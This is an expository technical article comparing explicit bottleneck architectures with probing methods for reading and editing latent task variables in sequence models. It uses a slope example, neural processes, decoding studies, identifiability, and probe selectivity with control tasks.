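# Reading and editing latent variables in sequence models: explicit bottlenecks and probes compared

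## Latent variables and two ways to find them in a model

A latent variable is a quantity that shapes a set of data but does not appear in it. Statisticians have worked with such variables for more than a century. Psychologists infer general intelligence from scores on many different tests, and economists infer quality of life from measurable things such as wealth, health and employment. A simpler example is the slope of a line when the data consist only of points on that line.

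A sequence model takes in an ordered list of items, such as words or measurements, and predicts an item that is missing or comes next. Nearly all sequence models are now neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training. Good prediction often depends on a latent variable, something the list does not state, such as the rule behind a set of examples. To understand or correct a model, researchers want to find this variable inside it, read its value and change it. They can build the model so that the variable has to pass through one known place, or they can train an ordinary model and search its internal numbers afterwards.

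### Transformers, hidden states and in-context learning

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at one layer and one position is a hidden state. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write the work of layer $\ell$ as

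$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ stands for the hidden states after the layer and $h'_\ell$ for the hidden states after its attention step. Each layer adds to what was there before. The attention step moves information between positions, while the MLP step, a small network of its own, transforms each position separately.

In attention, the transformer computes a query, a key and a value vector from the hidden state at each position. It takes the dot product of one position's query with the key of each position it may draw on, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The position then receives the weighted average of the value vectors, so the positions whose keys best match its query contribute most.

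In in-context learning, a trained transformer picks up a task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. For example, given "hot, cold; tall, short; early," it can answer "late". *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* (Mittal, Elmoznino et al., 2024) describes this setting with a few terms. The context is the set of examples in the input, $\mathcal{D} = \{(x_i, y_i)\}$. The query is the new input $x_*$ for which the model must predict an answer (from here on, "query" has this meaning, not its meaning in attention). The task latent, $z$, is the latent variable that all examples in one context share. Each answer is given by $y = g(x, z)$, where the function $g$ stays the same across contexts and $z$ changes.

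### The slope example

Let the context be the two points (1, 2) and (2, 4), and let $g(x, z) = zx$. The task latent is the slope, $z = 2$.

Machine A infers $z$ and then predicts. It can get the slope by least squares, the usual way of fitting a line to points:

$$\hat z = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2} = \frac{1 \cdot 2 + 2 \cdot 4}{1^2 + 2^2} = 2.$$

Machine A then multiplies the query by $\hat z$, which gives 3 at $x = 1.5$ and 12 at $x = 6$. It no longer needs the examples after the first step. Given the slope, the context adds nothing to the prediction, so $p(y_* \mid x_*, z, \mathcal{D}) = p(y_* \mid x_*, z)$. Statisticians call this kind of inference parametric because a small, fixed set of numbers replaces the examples.

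Machine B has no step that works out a slope. It compares the query with each context input and averages the context answers, with more weight on the closer ones:

$$\hat y = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{K(x_* - x_i)}{\sum_j K(x_* - x_j)}.$$

Here $K$ is a kernel, a function that shrinks as the distance grows. The textbook chapter *Attention Pooling* calls this formula Nadaraya–Watson kernel regression. At $x = 1.5$ the query is equally far from both examples, so each gets a weight of one half and Machine B outputs 3, as Machine A does. At $x = 6$ the kernel $K(d) = e^{-d^2/2}$ gives the nearer example a weight of about 0.989, and the output is 3.98. No other kernel would let Machine B exceed 4, because the weights are never negative and always sum to 1, which keeps the output between the smallest and largest answers in the context.

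Machine B closely resembles attention. Another textbook chapter, *Queries, Keys, and Values*, points out that kernel regression treats the training inputs as keys and the training answers as values. *Transformer Dissection* (Tsai, Bai and colleagues, 2019) recasts attention itself as a kernel smoother, the family of methods Machine B belongs to. *A Coulomb Particle Model for Learning Kernel Attention in Transformers* (2026) notes that the denominator in softmax forces the output to be a weighted average, so a single attention step has a ceiling like Machine B's, set by its value vectors. A whole transformer has many layers, each with an MLP, and these can rescale that average, so it does not inherit Machine B's limit of 4. It could work like either machine, and *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) describes transformers in both ways, as fitting regression weights from the context and as kernel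 regressors.

Correct outputs do not show which machine one has. Testing between the examples may not help. With the kernel above, Machine B outputs 2.76 instead of 2 at $x = 1$, but a narrower kernel fixes that, and with a hundred examples spread between 0 and 3 it would follow the line closely over nearly the whole stretch. Machine B gets a query of 6 wrong, but a correct answer of 12 would still not prove that a machine had inferred a slope. Another machine could take the nearest example, multiply its answer by the query and divide the product by the example's input: $4 \times 6 = 24$, and $24 / 2 = 12$. On noiseless data this procedure agrees with Machine A at every query without computing the slope. Barez and colleagues make the general point that results on a finite test set do not guarantee any particular mechanism.

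Mittal and colleagues call comparing the query with the context a shortcut when a compact rule exists, because it may fail on queries far from the examples. But some data have no compact rule. If the points come from an arbitrary smooth curve, of the kind statisticians model with a Gaussian process, the task latent is the whole curve, which no finite list of numbers can fully describe. Machine A then has nothing manageable to infer, so it is sensible to compare the query with its neighbours instead.

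### Giving the variable a place, or searching for it

An engineer can make a transformer behave more like Machine A by splitting it into two networks. The first compresses the context into a fixed-size vector, $z_\psi(\mathcal{D})$. The second receives only that vector and the query. The vector is a bottleneck because information from the context must pass through it to reach the output. Mittal and colleagues trained models with and without this bottleneck on the same tasks. They call the split version an explicit model and the ordinary transformer, in which the query can attend to the whole context directly, an implicit model.

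$$\text{explicit: } p(y_* \mid x_*, z_\psi(\mathcal{D})) \qquad\qquad \text{implicit: } p(y_* \mid x_*, \mathcal{D})$$

In an explicit model, people know where to find the task latent before training starts, but in an implicit model they have to search for it. It may be scattered over several layers and positions, or, if the model works like Machine B, no step may compute it. The space to search is large even in small models. GPT-2 small is the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. For an input of 1,024 tokens, a single one of its attention layers stores roughly 1.6 million numbers as keys and values, according to *Queries, Keys, and Values*.

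### Tools for reading and changing hidden states

A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a variable from a model's hidden states. To probe for the slope, they would run the model on many contexts with known slopes, record the hidden state at one layer and position for each, and fit a linear formula that predicts the slope from the hidden state. If the formula also predicts the slope well from hidden states not used in the fitting, the slope is decodable at that layer and position.

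The logit lens needs no training. A model's output layer normally turns the last hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies that layer to a hidden state from an intermediate layer instead, and the scores rank the tokens the model would produce if the computation stopped there. The method can reveal only what single tokens express, and Barez and colleagues warn that intermediate hidden states may not be in the right format for the output layer.

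Both of these methods start from something people already have, either labels or a vocabulary. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a learned set, which usually has several times as many directions as the hidden state has entries. Training penalises reconstruction errors and the use of many directions at once. Researchers then inspect the inputs on which each direction is active and name it, which allows them to find variables that nobody had listed in advance.

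An intervention is a deliberate change to a value inside the model, after which the rest of the computation runs as usual. Researchers can replace the value with a number they choose, or they can copy part of a hidden state from a run on a different input, which is called an interchange intervention. To test a slope of 5, for example, they could copy from a run on the context (1, 5) and (2, 10).

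Researchers judge the result by comparing it with a counterfactual prediction, the output that would be correct if the latent variable had a different value. For a query of 1.5, changing the slope from 2 to 5 should change the output from 3 to 7.5. An intervention that moves the output away from 3 passes this test only if the new output matches 7.5.

### Five questions behind the word "interpretable"

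People call a model interpretable for quite different reasons. The word covers at least five questions, and the slope example is enough to distinguish them.

In Machine A, the variable is in a known place, because $\hat z$ is a single number that one step computes and the next step uses. A bottleneck gives a trained network such a place, but we may still not know how the variable is encoded there. The vector in the bottleneck might hold the slope itself, twice the slope, or a mixture of several quantities from which someone has to extract the slope.

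A probe can decode a latent variable from a model that never computes it, as Machine B shows. Suppose every context uses the inputs 1 and 2, and only the slope $z$ varies. The first context answer then always equals the slope, because $y_1 = z \cdot 1$. A probe that reads Machine B's stored copy of $y_1$ will therefore recover the slope without error, although Machine B never computes a slope.

*Does editing it give the right counterfactual?* If we change the stored $y_1$ from 2 to 5, the same probe reads a slope of 5. Machine B's output at $x = 1.5$ also changes, but to 4.5, the average of 5 and 4, instead of the 7.5 that a slope of 5 should give. In Machine A, overwriting $\hat z$ with 5 gives the correct output of 7.5.

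*Does the model use the variable well?* A copy of Machine A could have a faulty second step that treats every query above 3 as if it were 3. This copy still infers the correct slope and stores it in a known place, where a probe can read it. Editing the slope to 5 gives the correct output of 7.5 at $x = 1.5$. But at $x = 6$, with the unedited slope of 2, the output is 6 instead of 12. Inspecting $\hat z$ more closely would not reveal the fault, which is in how the second step uses it.

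A latent variable's name can be wrong even if it fits every example used to choose it. Suppose someone finds a number inside a model that rises and falls exactly with the slope, and labels it "slope". If all the contexts used the inputs 1 and 2, the number could instead be the average of the context answers, which in those contexts is always 1.5 times the slope. In the context (3, 6) and (4, 8), the slope is 2 but the average is 7, so someone reading that average as a slope on the old scale would get about 4.7, dividing 7 by 1.5. Names chosen in advance can also fit poorly. In a concept bottleneck, engineers train each unit to match a human-chosen label, but the unit may also carry information the label doesn't describe, which researchers call leakage. Barez and colleagues describe variants that deliberately let extra information into the bottleneck to recover accuracy, which makes part of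 its content uninterpretable.

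## What a bottleneck guarantees and what it leaves open

In an explicit model, a context network compresses the examples $\mathcal{D}$ into the vector $z_\psi(\mathcal{D})$, and a prediction network answers the query from that vector alone. The subscript $\psi$ stands for the weights of the context network, and $\gamma$, used below, stands for those of the prediction network.

The training loss measures only the error in the predicted answers. Its gradient passes back through the prediction network into the context network, and training adjusts the weights of both to reduce the loss. Training doesn't use the true task latent as a target for the context network, so the vector comes to hold whatever information helps the prediction.

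If two contexts produce the same vector, an explicit model must make the same prediction for both at every query:

$$z_\psi(\mathcal{D}) = z_\psi(\mathcal{D}') \;\Rightarrow\; p_\gamma(y_* \mid x_*, z_\psi(\mathcal{D})) = p_\gamma(y_* \mid x_*, z_\psi(\mathcal{D}')) \text{ for all } x_*.$$

An explicit bottleneck guarantees that the prediction depends on the context only through one vector, so that vector holds everything the examples contribute to an answer. In an implicit model with eight layers that reads 128 examples and a query, that information could be in any of 1,032 hidden states. The bottleneck's guarantee comes from the architecture alone and holds even with random weights, so it leaves open what the vector contains.

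### Neural processes

The design goes back to the conditional neural process, which Marta Garnelo and colleagues introduced in 2018. Its context network has two steps, set out in *On the Conditioning Consistency Gap in Conditional Neural Processes* (2026). An encoder $h$ turns each example into a vector of its own, and the model averages these vectors:

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(x_i, y_i).$$

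A decoder then takes $r$ and the query and returns the mean and variance of a normal distribution for the answer. Researchers train such a model to predict the answers for a whole data set, using a random part of that set as the context, as *Sparse Gaussian Neural Processes* (2025) describes.

A very small conditional neural process can do what Machine A does. Let the encoder be $h(x, y) = (xy, x^2)$. For the context points (1, 2) and (2, 4), it gives (2, 1) and (8, 4), which average to (5, 2.5). The decoder divides the first number by the second to get the slope, 2, and multiplies it by the query. This is the least-squares formula with both sums divided by $n$, the number of context points.

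A poor encoder loses the slope. With $h(x, y) = (x, y)$, the same context has the average (1.5, 3), but so does the context (1, 4) and (2, 2), where the answers fall as the inputs rise. *Characterizing the Representational Capacity of Neural Processes* (2026) calls two such contexts h-equivalent and proves that a conditional neural process makes the same prediction for both at every query. The decoder cannot recover what the context network drops because it has no other access to the examples.

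The original neural process, also from 2018, maps the context to a probability distribution over $z$ and passes a random draw from it to the decoder. Using the same draw for several queries makes their answers fit one curve. A conditional neural process predicts each answer independently, so a curve sampled from it point by point would look jagged. *The Neural Process Family* (2022), a survey, treats these two models as the foundation for all later models in the family.

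A model can be called a "neural process" without having a bottleneck between context and query. *In-Context In-Context Learning with Transformer Neural Processes* (2024) gives a general definition in which the encoder receives the query along with the context. Such an encoder can compute a different vector for each query, for instance one that holds only the examples nearest to it. Whether the guarantee applies therefore depends on what the encoder receives.

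Researchers have mostly judged neural processes by their predictions. Mittal and colleagues asked instead whether the bottleneck vector encodes the true task latent. They also replaced the averaging step with a transformer, so the context network can compare examples before compressing them.

### Reading the task latent from the bottleneck

Mittal and colleagues trained explicit and implicit models from scratch on tasks with known latent variables. The implicit model was an eight-layer transformer. The explicit model had a four-layer transformer as its context network, and its prediction network was either a second transformer of the same size or an MLP with three hidden layers of 512 units. They gave both kinds of model a comparable number of weights.

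Each context held between 16 and 128 examples, with the number drawn uniformly. Each token contained both $x_i$ and $y_i$ for one example. In the implicit model, the query was an extra token with a mask symbol in place of the missing answer, and all tokens could attend to each other.

To test whether the vector held the task latent, the researchers trained a linear readout (a probe) on it. They blocked the readout's error from flowing back into the context network, because otherwise training the readout could have put the latent into the vector. The readout could therefore find only what training on the answers had already put there.

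To measure how much a linear formula could extract from the examples themselves, they also trained a baseline readout directly on the context examples, joined into one long list. The table shows the baseline for each task in the units of the paper's plot, with the bottleneck's result in the last column.

| Task | Task latent | Baseline from the raw examples | Accurate readout from the bottleneck |
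|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Coefficients of a line | 0.49 | Yes |
| Nonlinear regression | Weights of a small neural network | 0.94 | No |
| Sinusoid regression | Amplitudes of three sine waves | 0.33 | Yes |
| Linear classification | Weights of a linear classifier | 0.86 | No |
| Nonlinear classification | Weights of a small neural network | 0.97 | No |
| Raven's Progressive Matrices (a pattern puzzle from IQ tests) | Rule behind the pattern | 0.5 | Yes |
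| Gene targeting (measurements of real cells) | Which genes the experimenters switched off | 0.0 | Yes |

The first five baseline scores look like mean squared errors, where lower is better, and the last two look like accuracies. The sinusoid task supports this reading. Its amplitudes are spread evenly between −1 and 1, so their variance is 1/3, and always guessing zero would give a mean squared error of 0.33. The linear baseline therefore learned nothing from the raw examples on that task.

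A linear formula fails on raw examples because the least-squares slope requires multiplying inputs by answers and then dividing, and a weighted sum of inputs and answers can do neither. A weighted sum can still estimate the intercept fairly well by averaging the answers. The paper describes the linear task as "affine", which suggests that its latent consists of a slope and an intercept. If so, a readout that misses the slope (error near 1) and finds the intercept (error near 0) would have an average error of about 0.5, close to the reported 0.49.

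On the tasks marked "Yes", the readout from the bottleneck scored much better than the baseline, although training used no labels for the latent. It would have scored no better than the baseline if the bottleneck had held only a copy of the examples, so the context network had done more than copy them.

In further linear regression runs, the latent was easier to decode with fewer inputs, more examples and a larger model. This is partly a matter of algebra. In one setting, each linear function had 250 coefficients and the context held between 75 and 125 examples, which gives at most 125 equations for 250 unknowns, too few for any network to recover all the coefficients.

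Mittal and colleagues published the study at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. As in the 2024 version, their main findings are that the bottleneck extracts the task latent, which makes the model easier to interpret, but does not generally improve its predictions outside the training distribution.

### When the data do not determine the latent

The readout failed on nonlinear regression and fell short on classification. Mittal and colleagues attribute the first failure to the difficulty of inferring the latent from the context. For classification, they write that locating the boundary between the classes takes more examples. Both explanations are plausible. The network that generates the nonlinear regression data has two inputs, 64 hidden units and one output, so it has at least 192 weights, while the context contains at most 128 answers. In classification, each label is 0 or 1,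 which carries much less information than a measured answer.

A second reason is that no number of examples can show how the researchers ordered the hidden units in the network that generated the data. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not the function the network computes, because its output is a sum over the hidden units and the order of a sum does not matter. With 64 hidden units there are more than $10^{89}$ possible orders, and a readout needs the original one to predict each weight at its original place in the list.

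Statisticians call a latent variable identifiable if the data and the constraints on the model determine it, possibly up to a stated transformation. The slope of a noiseless line is identifiable from any example whose input is not zero. The weights of the small network are identifiable at best up to the order of the hidden units and some rescaling, since doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weight out of it also changes nothing. (The units use the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero.)

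Linear classification, as the paper defines it, has a similar problem. The classifier has one weight vector for each of the two classes, computes a score from each and converts the scores into probabilities with softmax. Softmax depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 3 and 1 give the same probabilities as 4 and 2. Adding the same vector to both weight vectors therefore doesn't change the probability of any label. If the readout had to predict both weight vectors, each drawn from a standard normal distribution, its mean squared error could not fall below 0.5 even with unlimited data.

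A low decoding score may mean that the bottleneck lacks the rule, or only that the researchers compared the readout with one of many equivalent descriptions of the rule. For nonlinear regression, the low score seems to partly reflect a real failure, because the explicit model still predicted poorly when the researchers gave it the correct prediction function. A fairer target for the readout would be something all the equivalent descriptions share, such as the function's values at a few fixed inputs.

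### When training does not determine the code

Even a fully identifiable latent can take many forms in the bottleneck. Suppose the context network infers the slope $z$ but stores $5z$, and the prediction network divides by 5 before using it. The predictions are the same as if the bottleneck stored $z$. More generally, the context network can store $T(z)$ for any invertible function $T$, and if the prediction network first applies $T^{-1}$, every prediction stays the same, and so does the loss. Only incidental biases of the network or the optimiser can therefore make training more likely to produce one of these forms than another.

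Someone who reads the 10 as a slope will be wrong by a factor of five. They can correct this by calibrating on contexts with known slopes. If slopes of 2 and 3 give 10 and 15, the code is probably $5z$. A linear calibration fails when the network stores $z^3$. Slopes of 2 and 3 then give 8 and 27, and a slope of 4 gives 64, which a straight line through the first two points decodes as about 4.9.

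Reading an unlabelled bottleneck therefore requires a probe, just as reading an ordinary hidden state does, and the probe needs examples where the latent is already known. With a bottleneck, researchers know where to apply the probe. They also know that any information from the context that reaches the prediction passes through the bottleneck, which they would not know for a hidden state picked from an implicit model.

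Correct prediction constrains the code to some extent. If an explicit model answers every query correctly on noiseless lines, two contexts with slopes 2 and 5 must produce different vectors, because they need different answers at $x = 1$. The slope can therefore always be recovered from the vector, though it may be encoded in any form. The same argument applies to any task in which different latents give different answers to at least one query.

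A stronger result follows if the bottleneck holds only one number, which changes continuously with the examples. The number must always rise with the slope or always fall with it, and it can carry no other information about the examples. To see why, suppose that it varied among contexts with the same slope. By continuity, it would also vary for all nearby slopes, and each of these would need its own interval of the number line, or different slopes would share a value. This is impossible because there are uncountably many slopes, and a line can contain only countably many non-overlapping intervals.

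This argument fails with two numbers. The small neural process above stores (5, 2.5) for the context (1, 2) and (2, 4), and (25, 12.5) for the context (3, 6) and (4, 8). Both contexts have a slope of 2. The two stored numbers determine the slope, but they also show how large the inputs were. Such extra information can help when the data are noisy. A hundred noisy examples determine a slope more precisely than two do, so a model that has to output the uncertainty of its estimate should store the amount of evidence along with the estimate.

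Psychologists encountered this ambiguity long ago in factor analysis, the method behind many measures of intelligence. Rotating the inferred abilities into new mixtures of one another leaves the fit to the test scores unchanged. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026) relates the problem to classical theorems that obtain a unique latent variable by restricting the family of models or adding observations. These conditions generally fail for a highly flexible pretrained generator, so researchers have to choose a useful description among many that produce the same distribution of outputs.

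In an explicit model, a flexible prediction network can decode almost any encoding of the slope, so the bottleneck need not hold the slope itself. If the network is replaced with the multiplication $y_* = b\,x_*$, where $b$ is the number in the bottleneck, the model can answer correctly only if $b$ equals the slope.

### How many examples fit through

The bottleneck is supposed to make the model summarise the context. Mittal and colleagues describe their vector as much smaller than the full context and argue that this rules out shortcuts that avoid inferring the latent. Whether it does so depends on the task. They list 256 latent dimensions for the context network in the main runs and explicitly state a bottleneck size of 256 for the further linear regression runs.

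Suppose the bottleneck in the main runs also had 256 numbers. In the main linear regression task, each input and each answer is a single number, so the largest context, 128 examples, contains 256 numbers and would just fit. In the tasks with two inputs, each example takes three numbers, so 85 examples would fit. In the Raven's puzzle, the context has six cells with four attributes each, or only 24 values. The bottleneck is narrow compared with the context in the gene task, where each cell comes with measurements of 5,000 genes, and in the further runs with 100 inputs, where even 75 examples contain 7,575 numbers.

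A theorem in *Characterizing the Representational Capacity of Neural Processes* puts the limit in the same place. When a model averages vectors of length $d$, two different contexts of $n$ examples must share an average as soon as

$$n > \frac{d}{d_x + d_y},$$

where $d_x$ and $d_y$ are the numbers of values in an input and in an answer. For $d = 256$ and single-number inputs and answers, this means more than 128 examples, one more than the largest context in the study. The theorem concerns averaging, but the count of dimensions behind it applies to any context network that computes a continuous function, and so to a transformer as well.

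The same work gives a bound for the smooth random curves of a Gaussian process. The ideal prediction from $n$ answers varies along up to $n$ independent directions, and a bottleneck with $d < n$ numbers can preserve only $d$ of them. The share of the variation that it must lose is at least

$$1 - \frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_d}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_n}.$$

Here $\lambda_1$ is the amount by which the prediction varies along its most variable direction, $\lambda_2$ the amount along the next, and so on. If the prediction varies equally along all directions, a bottleneck of 32 numbers for 128 examples loses three quarters of the variation. Smooth curves vary mostly along a few directions, so less is lost. Mittal and colleagues included a Gaussian process task, but they used 256 numbers for at most 128 examples, so the bound would not apply to it.

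On the narrower tasks, then, the context network could copy the examples into the bottleneck, and the prediction network could compare the query with the copies. This would be Machine B with a bottleneck in the middle. The guarantee would still hold, because the context would influence the prediction only through the vector, but the model would never have to infer a rule.

The decoding results make pure copying unlikely on the tasks where the readout beat the baseline, but the vector could still hold the slope in some of its numbers and a rough copy of the examples in others. Shrinking the bottleneck would test this directly. If a model with a bottleneck of one or two numbers predicted the noiseless lines as well as a model with 256, accurate prediction would evidently not require the copies, because the smaller bottleneck would have no room for them.

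A wide bottleneck also does not ensure that training uses the width. *Provable Transformer Context Compression for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares learned bottlenecks with a proven lower bound on the error of any context of $m$ numbers. In its tasks, a model estimates future rewards in a world of 24 states from 192 recorded steps. In one pilot, a standard transformer block, applied 40 times in a row, produced the summary from the raw records. Its error was 1.9 for every $m$, compared with 2.6 for always predicting zero and 2.1 for the best summary of the simplest kind. Since extra width did not reduce the error, the obstacle must have been in the learning.

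### Fixing the meaning before training

Researchers can avoid much of this ambiguity by deciding in advance what the latent means, for example by writing down the formula that links it to the data. In *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation*, Mittal, Bracher and colleagues (2025) choose a formula with parameters $\theta$, such as a line plus noise, and train a network to turn a data set into a probability distribution over $\theta$. The fixed formula replaces a learned prediction network, so a number in the position of the slope has to act as a slope. They contrast this approach with neural processes, whose latent they call unstructured.

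A network that infers parameters from a data set can be trained with a forward or a reverse objective. The forward objective uses simulated data and rewards the network for giving high probability to the exact parameters that generated each data set. The reverse objective rewards parameters that explain the data and were plausible before seeing it, whether or not they are the original ones. On nonlinear regression with one input, a transformer with a flexible output distribution had a prediction error of 16.1 after forward training and 0.39 after reverse training. Random parameters gave an error of 65.9, and fitting each data set separately gave 0.36.

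This probably happens because the hidden units can be reordered without changing the function they compute, so many lists of weights explain the data equally well. The forward objective trains the network to spread its probability over all of these lists. If its distribution cannot represent that many separate peaks, it also puts probability on the useless weights between them. The reverse objective allows the network to concentrate its probability on one good list. A fixed formula therefore gives the parameters a meaning only to the extent that it makes them identifiable.

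The other way is to show the network the true latents during training. Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?*, simulated data sets along with the latent variables that produced them, then trained a transformer to generate likely values of the latents for a new data set. Its samples closely resembled those from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a standard but much slower method that starts afresh for each data set. The approach requires a process that people can simulate, such as a regression or a mixture of normal distributions. Nobody has a comparable simulator for the intentions behind ordinary text.

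### Discrete codes and other unlabelled bottlenecks

The bottlenecks so far hold continuous numbers, which makes it hard to say how much information they carry. Discrete codes have an exact limit, because a choice among eight codes carries at most three bits. *Fast Decoding in Sequence Models using Discrete Latent Variables* (2018) describes an early transformer of this kind. During training, a network compresses the target sequence, such as a translation, into a shorter sequence of codes. A second network learns to predict these codes from the source sentence, and a decoder then produces the whole translation in parallel. Because the decoder also receives the source sentence, the codes need to carry only the information about the target that the source doesn't provide, and the guarantee of an explicit model doesn't cover what the decoder gets directly from the source.

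*Genie* (2024), by Jake Bruce, Michael Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind, uses the same arrangement for video. One network receives the frames so far and the next frame, and must represent the change with one of eight codes. Another network predicts the next frame from the earlier frames and the code. Because the second network already has the earlier frames, the code tends to represent what those frames don't determine, such as whether a game character jumps or keeps walking. People using the trained model choose a code at every step, so editing the latent is the normal way to use it. The codes have no names, so players have to try each one to learn what it does.

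In *Codebook Features* (2023), Alex Tamkin, Mohammad Taufeeque and Noah Goodman placed discrete bottlenecks throughout a network, replacing each hidden state with the sum of a few vectors, called codes, from a learned codebook. People can then inspect each hidden state as a short list of codes, but the method doesn't confine a task latent to one place, because codes occur at many layers and positions. In a network trained on sequences from a system that moves between a fixed set of states, activating the code for another state made the network continue the sequence as if the system were in that state. In language models, activating suitable codes shifted the topic of the text. To choose a code, the researchers first had to work out its meaning from the inputs on which it was active.

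Noise can similarly limit a continuous bottleneck. In *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs* (2023), Kevin Miller, Maria Eckstein and colleagues studied how animals learn from rewards by fitting recurrent networks, which carry a hidden state from one step to the next, to the choices of rats. Training penalised each number in the hidden state for the information it transmitted, and noise drowned out the numbers that did not improve the predictions enough to offset the penalty. When the researchers applied the method to artificial animals with known learning rules, the surviving variables matched the structure of those rules. These variables also came without names, so the researchers interpreted them by looking at how each one changed after a choice and its reward.

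François Fleuret's *The Free Transformer* (2025) shows what happens as the information limit rises. It adds a latent variable to the middle of a transformer that generates text. During training an encoder sets this variable after seeing the whole sequence, and during generation the model draws it at random. In a small test, each sequence contained a run of one letter at a random position and some random noise characters. With a low limit, the latent held the position of the letters, and with a higher one it held the noise as well. At the highest limit it held the entire sequence, and the model no longer generated correct sequences from random draws.

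## What a probe shows about a hidden state

Without a bottleneck, researchers have to choose where to apply a probe. They usually fix a position, such as the last token or the word whose grammatical role they want to predict, and train a separate probe at each layer.

### Training and scoring a probe

A linear probe on the hidden state $h_\ell$ has the form

$$\hat y = g(W h_\ell + b).$$

Training adjusts the probe's matrix $W$ and offset $b$ to reduce the prediction error on labelled examples, while the model's weights stay fixed. The function $g$ leaves the result unchanged when the probe predicts a number, such as the slope, and is the softmax function when the probe predicts a category. A nonlinear probe first passes the hidden state through one or more hidden layers of its own.

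Researchers then score the probe on examples held out from its training. They often report accuracy for categories, but many prefer AUROC for yes-or-no variables. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a random "yes" example a higher value than a random "no" example. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

A probe's score has to be compared with a baseline. If 90% of the examples have the same label, a probe that ignores the hidden state can reach 90% accuracy. Scores for different variables also can't be compared directly. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) probed the speech model wav2vec2 and recovered the speaker's identity with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, after correcting for how common each label was. They point out that these figures don't show whether speaker identity or speech sound shapes the hidden states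 more.

### From a high score to a claim about the model

Suppose a probe predicts the slope from a hidden state almost without error. People may want to conclude that the model uses the slope to answer. Written out, the argument is:

1. The probe predicts the slope well on held-out data.
2. So the hidden state supplies the slope, and the probe only reads it out.
3. So the model represents the slope in that hidden state.
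4. So later layers use the slope to produce the answer.

When a probe predicts a variable from a hidden state, the probe may have computed that variable from other information in the state. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, note that if a hidden state preserves everything about the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. For example, if a probe receives the points (1, 2) and (2, 4) and computes the slope, its success shows only that the points determine the slope.

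Even a simple probe may be detecting something correlated with the variable rather than the variable itself. Many words nearly always belong to one grammatical category, so a probe that detects the word can usually predict the category. Shen and colleagues warn that such a probe may reveal word identity rather than grammar. Machine B had the same problem, because its stored copy of the first answer always equalled the slope.

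Finally, later layers may not use a variable that the hidden state contains. Barez and colleagues mention information left over from earlier processing. In a transformer, each layer adds to the hidden state, so old information stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

A low probe score does not prove that the variable is absent from the model. The probe may have the wrong form or too few training examples, or the variable may be encoded at another position.

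### Two copies and an exclusive-or

Suppose a hidden state $(a, b)$ consists of two numbers, both equal to the slope $z$. The model outputs $a x_*$, where $x_*$ is the query, and does not use $b$. With a slope of 2 and a query of 1.5, the output is 3.

A probe on $b$ predicts the slope perfectly in every context. If we change $b$ from 2 to 5, the probe's prediction changes to 5 but the output stays at 3. Changing $a$ to 5 gives an output of 7.5, the correct counterfactual prediction. Probing both numbers together doesn't show which copy affects the output, because any two weights that add up to 1, such as (0, 1) or (1, 0), predict the slope perfectly.

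Suppose a hidden state contains two units, $u$ and $v$, each 0 or 1. The variable $z$ is their exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Later layers compute $z$ from the two units and output it, so flipping either unit always flips the output.

| $u$ | $v$ | $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

A linear probe computes $w_1 u + w_2 v + b$ and answers 1 if the result exceeds a threshold. The results for the two middle rows add up to $w_1 + w_2 + 2b$, and so do the results for the two outer rows. If the probe put both middle rows above the threshold and both outer rows below it, the sum for the middle rows would be larger. A linear probe therefore gets at most three of the four rows right, and one fitted by least squares predicts 0.5 for all of them.

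A small nonlinear probe solves the task by computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(u+v) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u+v-1)$, but it would score just as well on a model that uses $u$ and $v$ for unrelated purposes and never combines them. A nonlinear probe can therefore find a variable that the model never computes. A linear probe avoids this particular solution, but it can miss a variable that the output depends on.

### Control tasks

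Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure how much a probe can do by itself. They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018, with probes that predict the part of speech of each word, such as noun or verb. For the control task they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and gave every occurrence of the word that tag. If "dog" gets the tag for adverbs, it counts as an adverb in every sentence. No rule of language links the words to their random tags, so the probe has to memorise them one by one. Held-out sentences don't prevent this, because most of their words also occur in the training sentences. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

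$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe was a tenth of a percentage point more accurate on the real task but much better at memorising. Reducing its hidden layer to 10 units raised the selectivity to 16.6 and left the accuracy at 97.2%. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular way to constrain probes, did not help on this task.

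The two probes also made different mistakes. In the name "Environmental Systems Co.", the nonlinear probe tended to label "Systems" as a plural proper noun, although the correct tag is singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined separate signs that the word was plural and that it was a proper noun. If so, the label came partly from the probe's own computation.

Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. The untrained network in the table is a recurrent network with random weights that takes ELMo's word vectors as input.

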